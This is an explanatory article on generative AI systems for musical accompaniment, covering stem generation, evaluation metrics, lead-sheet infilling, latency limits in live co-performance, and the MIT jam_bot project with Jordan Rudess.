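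Generating one part at a time lets the musician decide the order, but each new part has to fit the mistakes in the earlier parts. *Stemphonic* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead generates all the requested parts in one pass, starting them from the same random noise to keep them synchronised. This makes a full mix 25–50% faster to produce. Users can also specify when each part plays.

Musicians can also run an open model on their own computers. *ACE-Step 1.5* (Gong, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes one that turns a vocal into a backing track, regenerates chosen passages, and produces a song in under ten seconds on a consumer graphics card. Its Lego mode adds one stem at a time to a mix.

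In *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether a generated part responds to the music it accompanies. They replaced this context with a different song, generated the part again, and measured how closely the new part's harmony followed each context. They did this for their own system, MixAudio, and for ACE-Step in Lego mode. On their scale, an unrelated pair scores 0.02 and a real part scores 0.20 with its own song.

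| Harmonic similarity | MixAudio | ACE-Step 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| To the original context, before the swap | 0.21 | 0.10 |
| To the original context, after the swap | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| To the new context, after the swap | 0.21 | 0.06 |

MixAudio's harmony changed with the song. ACE-Step copied the tone of its reference recording well, but its notes hardly depended on the song, and its parts resembled one another more than MixAudio's did. The comparison somewhat favours MixAudio, which also receives the key and beat positions as data. The team swapped these along with the audio, so some of the change in harmony may come from the key label. The team also used the smaller version of ACE-Step because the larger one produced badly damaged sound in this mode.

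Suno Studio is the commercial tool a guitarist is most likely to encounter. Without a technical report to go by, users can run a rough version of the swap test by changing the chords in bars 5 and 6, generating new bass lines several times with the same prompt, and checking whether they change to match.

### How researchers measure fit

The usual test of timing runs a beat tracker, a program that estimates where the beats fall, on both the musician's part and the new one. A beat in the new part counts as correct if it lies within 70 milliseconds of a beat in the original. The score combines precision *P*, the share of the new part's beats that are correct, with recall *R*, the share of the original beats that the new part matches:

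*F* = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

If the guitar recording has 48 beats and a drum part marks every other one exactly, *P* = 1, *R* = 0.5 and *F* = 0.67. A half-time groove can therefore get a mediocre score even though many blues players would be happy with it. The tolerance is also wider than the 50 milliseconds in Ding's study of separated drums, so the score is even less sensitive to a drummer's feel.

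Fang, Wang and Fujinaga (2026) used generated percussion as a beat tracker in *Can Music Generation Models Tap Along?* Their own model, which they trained on patterns ranging from plain clicks to drum grooves, scored about 0.85 against human annotations of 999 songs. Two other generators scored lower. They produced drums that sounded more like real performances, but they often missed the beat or added arbitrary fills.

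A model that predicts each token partly from its own previous output is especially prone to drift, because it can continue the rhythm it has already started instead of following the song. To reduce drift, Fang and colleagues replaced the model's own history with silence in 80% of the training steps. Without this step, the score on their validation songs was 0.31. They also used guidance to strengthen the influence of the song. Most of the remaining errors were beats at half or double the tempo, or on the off-beat. A solo guitar is hard for any such system to follow because drums give the clearest cue to the beat.

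To compare the harmony of two parts, researchers often reduce each bar to a chroma vector, 12 numbers that show how much of the sound falls on each note name from C to B, and then compare the vectors. *D3PIA* (2026), a paper on piano accompaniment for pop songs, lists other measures, including the number of notes outside the key, the number of beats on which the accompaniment has exactly the right chord, and a score that gives partial credit for shared chord notes.

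The count of notes outside the key would be a poor guide for the guitarist. A blues in A uses the chords A7, D7 and E7, and both the G in A7 and the C in D7 lie outside A major. In the common form with seven bars of A7, three of D7 and two of E7, a bass line that plays the four notes of each chord once per bar has 10 of its 48 notes outside the key, or 21%. A line that plays only the root of each chord has none, so it would score better despite being duller.

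Other measures score the music with a neural network. The network in *COCOLA* (2024) is trained to give high similarity to groups of stems from the same moment of a song and low similarity to groups from different moments, so its score covers rhythm and harmony together. *Streaming Generation for Music Accompaniment* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports these scores for songs that a computer rendered from MIDI. Real parts averaged 61.3, randomly paired parts 47.9, and a model on the StemGen pattern 60.4. Another offline model scored 55.7, which is 58% of the way from random pairing to the real part. Models that have to play in real time, without access to what comes next, scored close to the random level.

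Audio quality usually means the Fréchet Audio Distance, or FAD. A network turns each clip into a list of numbers, and the formula compares the averages *m* and covariances *C* of the real clips (*r*) and the generated clips (*g*):

FAD = |*m_r* − *m_g*|² + tr( *C_r* + *C_g* − 2(*C_r C_g*)^½ )

Here tr adds up the diagonal entries of the matrix, and a lower score is better. The formula compares whole collections of clips, so if researchers compute it on the new parts alone, as Parker and colleagues did, shuffling the parts among the songs wouldn't change the score. Even on full mixes, it is a poor way to rank systems across papers. *HAFM* (2026) reports 1.71 for backing tracks to vocals from a standard set of songs, while SingSong's largest model scored 1.28 on vocals from the same set three years earlier. This doesn't show that the older model is better, because the score also depends on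 the network and the real clips used for comparison. Modrzejewski and colleagues add that FAD correlates only weakly with what people prefer in music.

Listener ratings measure fit most directly, but they take time to collect and are rarely available while developers are still adjusting a model. For this reason, *Accompaniment Prompt Adherence* (2025) proposes an automatic substitute that needs no training of its own. Nistal and colleagues used what seems to be an earlier version of it to evaluate Diff-A-Riff. Parts generated from the music alone scored 0.23, close to the 0.11 for unrelated parts and far from the 0.93 for real ones, but listeners placed them about halfway between unrelated and real parts. Nistal and colleagues suspect that differences in sound quality and tone affect the score as well as fit.

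None of these tests directly measures dynamics. A good drummer plays more quietly when the guitarist does, and builds towards the last chorus. Parker and colleagues compare generated and real music on pitch, key, chords, beats and structure, among other features, but not on loudness. The listening tests for SingSong and Diff-A-Riff used ten-second clips, which are too short to include a gradual build. A model could probably score well on most of these tests without following the guitarist's dynamics at all.

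### A worked example: bass and drums for 12 bars of guitar

Suppose the guitarist's blues in A runs at 96 beats per minute, so 12 bars would last 30 seconds at a steady tempo. The guitarist played without a click, slowed to 92 for the last four bars and played bar 11 very quietly. A model with ten-second windows covers only about four bars at a time, so its output has to be stitched together and may end up at the wrong point in the 12-bar form.

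The guitarist asks for bass first, keeps one candidate, mixes it with the guitar, and then asks for drums to fit both. The results might look like this:

| Candidate | What the guitarist hears | What the scores would show | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bass 1 | The root of the chord on every beat, correct and dull | Excellent harmony and timing | Ask again with a recording of a livelier bassist as reference |
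| Bass 2 | A good walking line that stays on A7 in bar 5, so its C♯ clashes with the C in the guitar's D7 | A good average, since 11 of 12 bars fit | Regenerate bar 5, or change the notes in MIDI |
| Drums 1 | A steady shuffle that keeps going at 96 | A good score for eight bars, then a drop | Move the hits by hand, or record the guitar again with a click |
| Drums 2 | A shuffle that follows the slowdown, stays loud in bar 11 and puts a fill over the guitar's closing phrase | High on every measure | Turn down bar 11 and cut the fill |

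Even slowing from 96 to 92 beats per minute puts a fixed drum part out of time, because each beat then lasts 652 milliseconds instead of 625. Drums that stay at 96 gain about 27 milliseconds per beat, pass the 70-millisecond tolerance after three beats and are two thirds of a beat early by the end.

Recording the guitar again with a click solves this problem, but it removes the slowdown, and the musician has adapted to the tool. The guitarist also has to notice each fault, which takes much the same listening skill as directing a band. The software in this example only generates a part to fit the guitar, whereas a bassist in the room might have told the guitarist to leave more space in bar 9. Once a draft is usable, the guitarist still has to decide whether to release the generated bass, replay it, or pay someone to play it better.

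### Filling gaps in a lead sheet

Any model that predicts the next token can continue a piece by treating the musician's passage as music it has already written. Filling a gap (infilling) is harder, because a model that works from left to right writes bar 5 before it reaches the existing music in bar 9 that the new passage has to lead into.

*MIDI-LLM* (Wu, Carlton and colleagues, 2025) uses a method called anticipation to generate music around notes the user has already fixed. It describes each note with three tokens, one for the starting time, one for the length, and one for the instrument and pitch together. The software inserts the user's later notes into the sequence five seconds before they sound, which is two bars ahead at 96 beats per minute in 4/4, and uses a separate set of tokens to mark them as given. The output is notes rather than audio, so the user can change any of them afterwards.

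The team started from Llama 3.2, a small language model from Meta, and trained it first on a mixture of MIDI files and text about music, then on MIDI files with descriptions, and finally on 67,000 lead sheets, which are scores that give only a melody and its chords. They tested it in Hookpad, a web editor for writing lead sheets. *Hookpad Aria* (2025) describes an earlier form of Hookpad's paid assistant. Users could ask for a new lead sheet from scratch, or for a melody, chords or both to fill a selected passage. They could also set the genre, the mood and five musical qualities, such as how unusual the chords should be. Continuation was not a separate task, though filling a gap at the end of a song would have much the same result.

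Over seven days, 58 hobbyist songwriters listened to 4,002 suggestions and accepted 594, or 14.8%. The suggestions came from the assistant's previous model, which ignores text settings, from MIDI-LLM with the text settings removed, and from the full MIDI-LLM. Users didn't know which model had produced each suggestion.

When generating lead sheets from scratch, users accepted 13.0% of the full model's suggestions and 7–8% of the other models'. The evidence for this gap is moderate, since the difference is significant at the 10% level but not the usual 5%. For infilling, the previous model did as well or better, and was clearly ahead on chords. Wu and colleagues suggest that a user's text settings may have clashed with the surrounding music, that writers may care more about continuity than genre when infilling, or that they were used to the old model's style.

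The field study fixed the guidance weight at 3. In the team's own tests, that was enough for text settings to affect the output when the model wrote from scratch, but infilling needed 7 or more. The infilling comparison was therefore a weak test of whether writers want text control when they fill a gap.

After the study, the team gave MIDI-LLM to all users of the assistant, and accepted suggestions rose by 22%, to about 1,500 a day. The figure is the change in the daily total after the release, with no comparison group. Users may have accepted a larger share of suggestions, or they may have asked for more because the feature was new.

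### What an acceptance rate says about creative value

The 14.8% acceptance rate may understate how often writers found something to keep, because they may have seen several suggestions at once. The description of the study implies that each request brought one suggestion from each of the three models. If so, and if a writer could accept only one, the highest possible rate would be 33%. The 594 acceptances would then come from 1,334 requests, so writers would have accepted a suggestion about 45% of the time. That figure is more relevant than 14.8% to a writer stuck on a bridge.

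An accepted suggestion is one that the writer put on the page, but they may have deleted it a minute later, rewritten most of it, or abandoned the song. The acceptance rate also leaves out suggestions that helped without being accepted, such as a wrong chord that made a writer realise what the right one was. A tool could raise its rate by offering safer chords, which are easy to accept. The comparison between the three models is more informative than the overall rate because the same writers judged all three under the same conditions. It shows which model they preferred, but not whether they would have written better songs without an assistant.

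Similar doubts apply to what users say about such tools. Producers in *AI-Assisted Music Production* (2025) often found generated loops inspiring but disagreed about how much control they had. *Decomposing the Associative Chain* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested a method that leads people step by step from a story to musical features, in studies with 188 and 60 participants. Participants reported clearer expression and more control, but these are their own impressions of the process, and the method was aimed mainly at non-experts.

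Suggestions might make songs more alike, though the evidence concerns the models and not the songwriters. Without guidance, MIDI-LLM often ignored changes in the text settings when it filled a gap. More than a quarter of the bars it wrote for the same gap had identical chord notes under different settings, so a writer who switches from "melancholic" to "playful" may get much the same chords back. Whether different writers' songs would also become more alike is a separate question, and it depends on how much they edit. Testing this would require randomly assigning writers to finish songs with or without suggestions, then having listeners judge the songs' quality and similarity without knowing which were which. None of the studies described here, including the Hookpad study, did this.

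## Timing when a model plays live with a musician

The accompaniment tools in the last section receive all 12 bars of the guitarist's blues before they produce a note, so a slow computer only means a longer wait. On stage, the bass note for bar 5 has to sound together with the guitar chord in bar 5, so the software must choose the note before it receives the chord. A faster computer shortens the added delay from recording the sound, computing a response and playing it back, but it does not remove this problem.

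At 120 beats per minute, a beat lasts 500 milliseconds and a sixteenth note lasts 125. Musicians playing in the same room work with much shorter delays. Sound travels about 34 centimetres per millisecond, so two musicians five metres apart hear each other 15 milliseconds late, and two on opposite sides of a 15-metre stage hear each other 44 milliseconds late. Wu and colleagues, whose study of streaming accompaniment is discussed below, cite a 2004 experiment in which Chris Chafe and colleagues had pairs of people clap a rhythm together with an artificial delay between them. Once the delay passed roughly 12 milliseconds, the pairs tended to slow down, because each person was waiting for a clap that arrived late. Musicians can cope with somewhat longer delays, but a sixteenth note is far outside the normal range.

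People can't react that quickly either. A response to an unexpected sound takes more than 100 milliseconds, so a drummer who lands on beat 3 with the bassist has predicted beat 3 from what came before. Software can also predict, and if its delay is known, it can compute each note early and play it on time, but the note can't reflect the musician's most recent playing.

Modrzejewski and colleagues point out that speed and responsiveness are separate properties. A model that generates a minute of music in 30 seconds is fast enough to play without gaps. But if it works in ten-second blocks, a change in a guitarist's playing could take more than ten seconds to affect the output.

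### Taking turns

Timing is much easier to handle when the musician and the model take turns. *The Ghost in the Keys* (Bradshaw, Spangher and colleagues, 2025) describes Aria-Duet, which runs on a Yamaha Disklavier, an acoustic piano that records key and pedal movements as MIDI and that a computer can play by moving the keys. The pianist plays a passage and presses the left pedal. A language model, Aria, then continues the music on the same keys until the pianist presses the pedal again. Aria's developers trained it on solo piano performances that software had transcribed into MIDI, from a collection of more than 100,000 hours.

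A language model needs to process the whole passage before it can add to it. On the team's Apple computer, doing this after the pedal press took one to two seconds, or two to four beats at 120 beats per minute. The team instead had the model process the passage in small pieces while the pianist was still playing and store the intermediate results, so that only the last few notes remained when the pianist pressed the pedal.

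Notes that the pianist is still holding at that moment cause a further difficulty, because Aria's format requires the length of each note before the model predicts the next one. When the program cut these notes off, the model tended to continue in the same abrupt, staccato manner. Aria-Duet instead estimates how long the pianist would have held them and corrects the stored results. This takes 100 to 200 milliseconds, or 0.2 to 0.4 of a beat at 120 beats per minute. A pianist would probably not notice such a short gap between two phrases as a fault.

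The piano adds a delay of its own. The hammer reaches the string sooner for loud notes than for soft ones, so a chord with a loud top note would come out slightly spread if the computer sent all its notes together. A key also has to come back up before it can strike again. The Disklavier's built-in playback solves both problems by delaying every note by 500 milliseconds, a full beat at 120 beats per minute. Bradshaw and colleagues measured the delay at different loudness levels and used the results to decide when to send each note. Their program skips any note that would come out too late. If the model repeats a pitch, the program changes the release time of the earlier note so the key has time to reset.

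Tests with pianists led to two other changes. The first version of Aria imitated the sustain pedal by striking notes again, which pianists found jarring on a real instrument, so the team retrained the model to work the pedal. Aria also tended to complete famous pieces when a pianist started one, which annoyed classically trained players who like to improvise from known repertoire. Retraining on a collection with fewer duplicate recordings reduced this.

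The evidence that Aria plays well in this setting is limited to the pianists' favourable reactions and the team's own analysis of a three-minute video with eight prompts. In the video, Aria stays in unusual scales and keeps up a ragtime rhythm, and the team found no copied passages. Its responses to the two newly written pieces were less inventive. None of this evidence concerns timing, which the design handles well.

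The jam_bot, which researchers at MIT developed with the keyboardist Jordan Rudess, also uses a language model to improvise. Alternation suits music with clear phrases, such as a jazz chorus in which soloists trade four bars each. It is of little use for accompaniment, because a bassist accompanying a guitarist has to play at the same time as the guitarist.

### Future visibility and chunk length

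The oldest way to have software play at the same time as a musician is to give it the score in advance. Since the 1980s, researchers have built score followers, programs that compare a live performance with a notated score and play a prepared accompaniment in step. A score follower has to work out where the soloist is in the score, but it doesn't have to predict which notes come next. An improvisation has no score, so the model also has to predict the harmony and rhythm.

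Wu and colleagues describe this task with two numbers. Future visibility, written *f* here, is the time between the start of the passage that the model is about to generate and the newest input it has received from the musician. Chunk length, *k*, is how much music the model generates at a time. If *x* is the musician's part and *y* the model's, then at time *t* the model draws

*y*(*t* to *t*+*k*) from *p*( *y*(*t* to *t*+*k*) | *y*(up to *t*), *x*(up to *t*+*f*) )

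With a positive *f* the model receives some of the music that it is supposed to accompany, which is only possible with a recording. With *f* = 0 it receives everything up to the present instant. Live use requires a negative *f*, and two conditions have to hold:

- |*f*| ≥ the system's total delay + a safety margin
- time needed to compute a chunk ≤ *k*

If the total delay is 150 milliseconds and the margin is 50, then *f* = −0.2 seconds. With one-second chunks, the chunk that starts at 10.0 seconds depends on guitar playing up to 9.8 seconds. When that chunk ends at 11.0 seconds, the newest input is 1.2 seconds old, or 2.4 beats at 120 beats per minute. In general, the age of the newest input rises from |*f*| to |*f*| + *k* over a chunk of length *k*. Longer chunks give the computer more time to spare, but they reduce the musician's influence on the music.

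Wu and colleagues trained separate models for a range of settings and tested them on 1,024 ten-second clips, using the automatic score for fit from the last section, on which real parts averaged about 61 and unrelated parts about 48. With chunks of 20 milliseconds, the shortest they used, the results were:

| Future visibility | In beats at 120 | Score | Share of the way from an unrelated part to a real one |
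|---|---|---|---|
| +1 s | +2 | 55.60 | 57% |
| +0.1 s | +0.2 | 55.02 | 53% |
| 0 | 0 | 52.26 | 32% |
| −0.1 s | −0.2 | 50.78 | 21% |
| −0.2 s | −0.4 | 50.46 | 19% |
| −1 s | −2 | 50.25 | 17% |

Most of the change happens within 100 milliseconds of zero. One likely reason is that 100 milliseconds of future audio include the attack and pitch of the note the model has to match, whereas a model that is 100 milliseconds behind has to predict them.

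The last rows have a more worrying explanation, which is that these models were mostly ignoring the musician and continuing their own earlier output. When the team gave the models the wrong song as input, the scores at −0.2 seconds and below did not change. Longer chunks made the scores for negative visibility even worse.

The models did somewhat better in an earlier set-up where the input always contained every other instrument in the song, getting 30% of the way to a real part at −0.2 seconds instead of 19%. A lone guitarist gives a model less information than a full band does, so the lower figure is probably closer to the blues example. The listening test, with 24 people, used models from the easier set-up. Even there, the model that worked one second ahead won fewer comparisons than an unrelated part, although the difference was not statistically significant.

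Wu and colleagues blame the training method. Their models learned to predict the next token from finished songs, which contain few of the mistakes and recoveries that occur when people play together. If they are right, a better method might make the delay less harmful. The systems described next keep the delay and try to limit its effects in different ways.

### Look-ahead with a diffusion model

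Diffusion models are particularly hard to use in live playing because they need several passes over an excerpt before any of it is usable. *Towards Real-Time Human-AI Musical Co-Performance* (Karchkhadze and Dubnov, 2026) describes a model that generates a bass, drum, guitar or piano part ahead of playback. It works on a six-second window that moves forward in steps of 1.5 seconds. At 9.0 seconds, for example, the program sends the musician's latest playing to the model, which has 1.5 seconds to generate the music for 10.5 to 12.0 seconds while the previous result plays.

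The bass note at 12.0 seconds therefore depends on guitar playing no later than 9.0 seconds, which is six beats earlier at 120 BPM. Only three of the six seconds in the window contain anything the guitarist has played.

To shorten the step, the team trained a second network to reach a similar result in two passes instead of ten, a technique called consistency distillation. Musicians use the system through Max/MSP, a common program for building live music set-ups, and the model can run elsewhere. The team measured complete cycles from a computer in San Diego to a server in Paris:

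| | Original model | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 s step (3 beats) | 981 ms, fast enough | 589 ms, fast enough |
| 0.75 s step (1.5 beats) | 889 ms, too slow | 497 ms, fast enough |
| 0.375 s step (0.75 beat) | 886 ms, too slow | 494 ms, too slow |

In the last row, the network connection alone takes 290 milliseconds. On an Apple laptop without a network, the distilled model needed 331 milliseconds for a 1.5-second step. Karchkhadze and Dubnov estimate that a step of about 0.28 seconds would be possible with their fastest graphics card in the same room, but they had not trained the model for steps that short.

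Speed was easier to improve than musical fit. On recorded songs, both the original and the distilled model scored higher for overall fit than Wu and colleagues' model when working 1.5 seconds ahead, but the comparison is rough because the two teams tested different sets of instruments. The original model's beats lined up with the song only modestly better than those of unrelated parts, and the distilled model's lined up about as well as those of unrelated parts. A guitarist could play with this system today and get a continuous bass line, but its beats would often miss the guitar's.

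### Scheduling notes instead of audio

A model that produces MIDI has far less to compute than one that produces sound, so it can update its accompaniment much more often. *Real-Time Language Model Jamming* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a MIDI system, StreamMUSE, that divides time into sixteenth-note ticks, each 125 milliseconds long at 120 beats per minute. The model predicts the accompaniment for each tick from the melody up to the previous tick.

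The musician's computer sends a request every *I* ticks, and each reply contains accompaniment for the next *G* ticks. Suppose *I* = 2, *G* = 5, and a reply takes 1.5 ticks to arrive. The request at tick 2 returns notes for ticks 2 to 6. Ticks 2 and 3 have begun when the reply arrives, so the program discards their notes, plays those for ticks 4 and 5, and keeps those for tick 6 as a backup. The reply to the request at tick 4 normally arrives in time to replace the tick 6 backup with newer notes, and it provides a backup for tick 8. If the reply to the request at tick 6 is late, the program plays the backup at tick 8, and tick 9 is silent.

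To make such gaps rare, Zheng and colleagues set two conditions, where *R* is the reply time in ticks, rounded up, that 95% of requests meet:

- *R* ≤ *I*, so that a reply arrives before the next request
- *G* ≥ *I* + *R*, so that the music already received covers the wait

A larger *G* covers more delays, but each reply takes longer to compute and its later notes depend on older playing. The same network delay also takes up more ticks in faster music. As the tempo rose from 90 beats per minute, the number of workable settings fell to 71% of its original value when everything ran on one machine, and to about a third when the model ran on another computer.

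The team fed in melodies from 64 pieces at 120 beats per minute and counted how often the program had something to play at each tick:

| Where the model ran | Setting (*I*, *G*) | Ticks covered | Average age of the notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same machine | 1, 3 | 99.5% | Under 1 ms |
| Another computer over Wi-Fi | 1, 3 | 38.1% | 68 ms |
| Another computer over Wi-Fi | 2, 5 | 95.4% | 181 ms |
| Rented cloud server | 2, 5 | 86.8% | 184 ms |
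| Rented cloud server | 4, 15 | 98.9% | 449 ms |

The last column, converted from the team's figures in ticks, shows how far into the model's reply each note lay. It slightly understates the delay because it leaves out the tick that the model always lacks. The cloud server gives nearly unbroken accompaniment, but its notes are almost a beat old.

On one machine, the live accompaniment was consonant with the melody for 82% of its duration, about the same as when the model worked offline. But the live versions did much worse than the offline one on a measure of how closely the music as a whole resembles real accompaniments (279 against 84, where lower is better).

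These melodies came from files that kept exact time. The system runs on a fixed clock, so a live pianist has to follow its tempo. The team reports that the model handles notes between ticks poorly because it learned only from exactly timed data. One misplaced note can set off a series of errors. That may be acceptable for pop songs with a click track, but it would quickly cause problems for a singer who stretches a phrase.

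### Training for the delay

*LiveBand* (Pasini, Nistal and colleagues, 2026) directly addresses the complaint about training. A conventional model is given the correct earlier part of the accompaniment during training, but in performance it has only its own output, which makes it prone to the drift described in the last section.

At each step, LiveBand receives the musician's sound up to that point and some random noise, but not its own previous output. It keeps only an internal memory of earlier steps. A second network, used only during training, examines about 12 seconds of accompaniment together with the music it belongs to and learns to distinguish real parts from generated ones. LiveBand learns to produce parts that this network cannot tell from real ones. A bass line that comes in slightly late and then settles can still pass as real, whereas a method that scores each moment separately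 would penalise both the late entry and the correction.

LiveBand generates audio in 93-millisecond frames, working one frame ahead. When a sound plays, the newest input used to generate it is therefore 93 to 186 milliseconds old, or 0.19 to 0.37 of a beat at 120 beats per minute. To keep up, LiveBand must generate each frame within 93 milliseconds. On an RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card from 2020, this took 84 milliseconds on average, and 44 after the team optimised the code.

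| On recorded songs | Overall fit | Beat agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Real part | 65.2 | 0.60 |
| LiveBand, 0.1 s ahead | 65.1 | 0.64 |
| LiveBand, 1 s ahead | 64.3 | 0.60 |
| Wu and colleagues' model, no delay | 59.7 | 0.30 |

Nineteen listeners also rated the parts from 1 to 5. For fit with the music, LiveBand got 3.4, against 4.1 for real parts and 2.2 for Wu and colleagues' model, which had the advantage of working with no delay. For sound quality, LiveBand got 2.6 and real parts 3.9, so a listener would easily hear that something was wrong.

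This is strong evidence that the poor results of Wu and colleagues come largely from the training method, but it is weaker evidence about playing with people. Pasini and colleagues tested on songs that a computer had rendered from MIDI, and a recording continues in the same way whatever the accompaniment does. The result at one second ahead also suggests that this music is quite regular, since a model can lose two beats of information and do almost as well only if those beats were easy to predict. The beat score rewards parts that stick closely to the pulse, which may be why LiveBand scored higher than real musicians' parts.

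### Magenta RealTime

Other live systems follow instructions instead of another player's sound. *Live Music Models* (Lyria Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) describes Magenta RealTime, a model that generates an endless stream of music while the user changes its style with text or audio examples. The software turns each description into a list of numbers and takes a weighted average, so the user can, for example, mix "techno" and "flute" in any proportion and move between them.

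The model generates audio in two-second blocks, each based on the previous ten seconds of music and the current style setting. Working in blocks lets the computer keep up with the heavy load of generating 400 tokens per second of audio. If the setting changes just after a block has started, the change takes effect only in the next block, so the delay is at least two seconds and in practice about three.

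A musician's sound could already enter this version through what *Live Music Models* calls audio injection. The program mixes the player's live audio with the model's recent output, and the model continues the mixture as if it were the music so far. The audience never hears the injected sound directly. The model may repeat a melody, change it, or pick up only its loudness or harmony. Because this influence arrives in two-second blocks, it works more like a suggestion than accompaniment.

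In June 2026, Google's Magenta team released Magenta RealTime 2, which generates audio one 40-millisecond frame at a time.

| | Magenta RealTime | Magenta RealTime 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music generated at a time | 2 s (4 beats at 120) | 40 ms (0.08 beat) |
| Delay between control and sound | About 3 s (6 beats) | About 200 ms (0.4 beat) |
| Controls | Text and audio examples | Text and audio examples, MIDI notes, drums on or off |
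| Tokens per second | 400 | 300 |
| Hardware | Powerful graphics card or Google's own chips | Apple laptop |

The old version processed all its context and settings together at the start of each block. The new one takes in the current settings at every frame and keeps a memory of recent music, dropping the oldest entries as it goes. Dropping them with no other change made the sound deteriorate badly, so the team added a small learned entry that always stays in memory. The larger model, with 2.4 billion parameters, needs a laptop with an M3 Pro or M2 Max chip, or better, and the smaller one runs on any recent MacBook.

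The frame accounts for only a fifth of the remaining 200 milliseconds, so shorter frames would not help much. The rest comes from computing the tokens, turning them into sound, and buffering the audio to avoid dropouts.

The player can use MIDI notes in two modes. In one, a key press sets both the pitch and the moment of attack, and the sound follows about 200 milliseconds later. In the other, called Auto-Strum, the player holds down a chord and the model controls when it is struck. With Auto-Strum, a keyboard player can hide the delay by pressing the next chord a little early and leaving the rhythm to the model. The player can also let the model add its own harmonies or limit it to the notes held.

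These workarounds don't work for drums. Magenta also trained the model on the timing of drum hits, so in principle a player could tap a rhythm and hear it played on a full drum kit. The team found this infeasible because the total response time is too long. At 120 beats per minute, a tap would sound 1.6 sixteenth notes late. A drum sound is nearly all attack, so no later part of the note can carry the rhythm, and tapping early by the right amount on every hit would be very hard. Magenta kept the drum signal only as a switch that turns the drums off. This is useful when a real drummer is playing, because a prompt such as "jazz" may otherwise add generated drums.

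At its release, Magenta RealTime 2 accepted recordings as examples of style but did not follow a player's live audio. Magenta listed that as future work to support jamming. To steer the model, a saxophonist would have to convert the instrument's sound to MIDI, which adds further delay. Other researchers have adapted open diffusion models to generate music in a stream. The next section covers musicians' trials of these Live Music Diffusion Models.

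### Which parts a model can play in time

The delays above rule out some musical roles and leave others almost untouched. What matters is how long the information that a part depends on stays valid. The limits in this table are estimates for music at 120 beats per minute:

| Role | What the part depends on | Delay it can absorb | Suitable systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | The key or a single pitch | Many beats | Either Magenta model |
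| Pad (long chords that fade in slowly) | The current chord | About half a beat, if chords last a bar | Magenta RealTime 2 with held MIDI notes |
| Answer to a phrase | A phrase that has ended | A short pause | Aria-Duet |
| Part over a repeating loop | The previous time round | Up to the length of the loop | A model with enough memory |
| Bass or drums at a steady tempo | Next chord and next beat, both predictable | A fraction of a beat | StreamMUSE and LiveBand, so far with recorded or prepared music |
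| Unison melody, shared accent, free tempo | What the player does at that instant | A few tens of milliseconds | None of these systems |

Loops are a good way around the delay, because the model can use what the musician played in the previous repetition, as long as its context covers the whole loop. A four-bar loop at 120 beats per minute lasts eight seconds. LiveBand's training excerpts last about 12 seconds, so it could have learned to use a full repetition. Karchkhadze and Dubnov's window contains only three seconds of the musician's playing, or a bar and a half, so the first bar would drop out of it long before the loop repeated.

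Free tempo is harder than steady tempo because a model that continues at the old tempo pulls ahead when the guitarist slows down, like the fixed drum part in the last section. If the guitarist eases from 120 to 116 beats per minute, the model gains 17 milliseconds per beat. The look-ahead diffusion system works from input that is three to six beats old, so its notes are 52 to 103 milliseconds early before the slowdown can affect them. LiveBand's delay of less than half a beat alone causes an error of only about 6 milliseconds. LiveBand would still need a beat or two to detect the change, and no one has reported testing whether it does.

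Human musicians share some of this limit. A bassist can't play a surprise chord at the same instant as a guitarist who has just thought of it, but can see the guitarist's hand move up the neck, catch a nod, or remember that this guitarist always goes to the fourth chord after that lick. The systems described here receive only sound or notes and, apart from one fine-tuned on a single artist, have no prior data on the player.

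Better training could also make a model's playing too cautious. Modrzejewski and colleagues describe a live accompaniment model that drifted towards safe, coherent but repetitive output when researchers rewarded it for fitting the musician's part. A second training stage, with a network that compared the model's playing with real music, reduced this. The dull root-note bass line from the last section would be especially safe for a model whose information is half a second old.

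The musician can also change the music to suit the model, by playing to a click, signalling chords early on a keyboard, or staying on one chord for longer than usual. Ambient and loop-based electronic music already work this way. A jazz trio would have to give up much of what its members do together to do the same. If a guitarist pauses in bar 11 of the slow blues, a model playing bass may keep going through the pause.

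## What happened when musicians performed and recorded with these systems

Most of the tests in the last section paired a model with a recording, but musicians were improvising with software long before such models existed. In the 1980s the trombonist George Lewis wrote Voyager, a program of hand-written rules that analyses a performer's notes and generates independent parts. *A Design Space for Live Music Agents* (Kim, Brade and colleagues, 2026) credits Voyager with an early vision of software that adds something to a performance, whereas the first score followers only kept up with a known piece. The OMax family of programs, which researchers at IRCAM began in the 2000s, records a performance as it happens, finds places where one phrase could join onto another, and jumps between them to play the recorded material in a new order.

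Kim and colleagues classified 184 systems that make music with people in real time, 153 from research papers and 31 from YouTube videos, all from before August 2025. In 75% of them, one person plays with one system. A third use older statistical methods such as Markov chains, which choose the next note based on how often each note has followed the current one. Only 6% use large generative transformers, and 64% do not adapt to the player. The percentages are approximate because about nine tenths of the systems were each classified by only one researcher.

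MIT's jam_bot, the best-documented recent case, is a duet, which is typical by these figures. Its technology is unusual, as is how closely its developers fitted it to one player.

### Jordan Rudess and the jam_bot

Jordan Rudess plays keyboards in the progressive metal band Dream Theater and runs a music software company. MIT Media Lab's *Jordan Rudess + jam_bot* dates his collaboration with the lab to 2023. Two graduate students, Lancelot Blanchard and Perry Naseck, did much of the work. Blanchard, who also has a degree in classical piano, built the models, and Naseck designed what the audience would see. *Developing Symbiotic Virtuosity* (Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues, 2024) responds to artists' fear that full-song generators will overshadow them by proposing to build generative models into instruments that a performer controls in real time. The team gave a demonstration with Rudess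 in April 2024 and a sold-out public concert on 21 September.

The jam_bot takes in MIDI from a keyboard and returns MIDI, which a synthesizer turns into sound. Its models are language models that predict the next notes, as Aria does in the piano duets of the last section. Blanchard started from models trained on an academic collection of transcribed music and trained them further on Rudess's own playing. During the concert, Rudess and the software exchanged roles:

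| Role of the jam_bot | What Rudess played | What the jam_bot generated |
|---|---|---|
| Accompanist | A melody | Chords to go with it |
| Lead | An accompaniment | A melody on top |
| Call and response | A few bars, then a pause | The next few bars in a similar style |

*The jam_bot, a Real-Time System for Collaborative Free Improvisation* (Blanchard, Naseck and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team got language models to play these roles. A plain language model only continues what came before, which suits call and response. For the other roles, the team changed the context the model receives and the conditioning that steers it. Rudess could switch roles while playing, sometimes with musical cues. According to Kim and colleagues, a root note in the lowest register cued the software to rephrase the melody he had just played.

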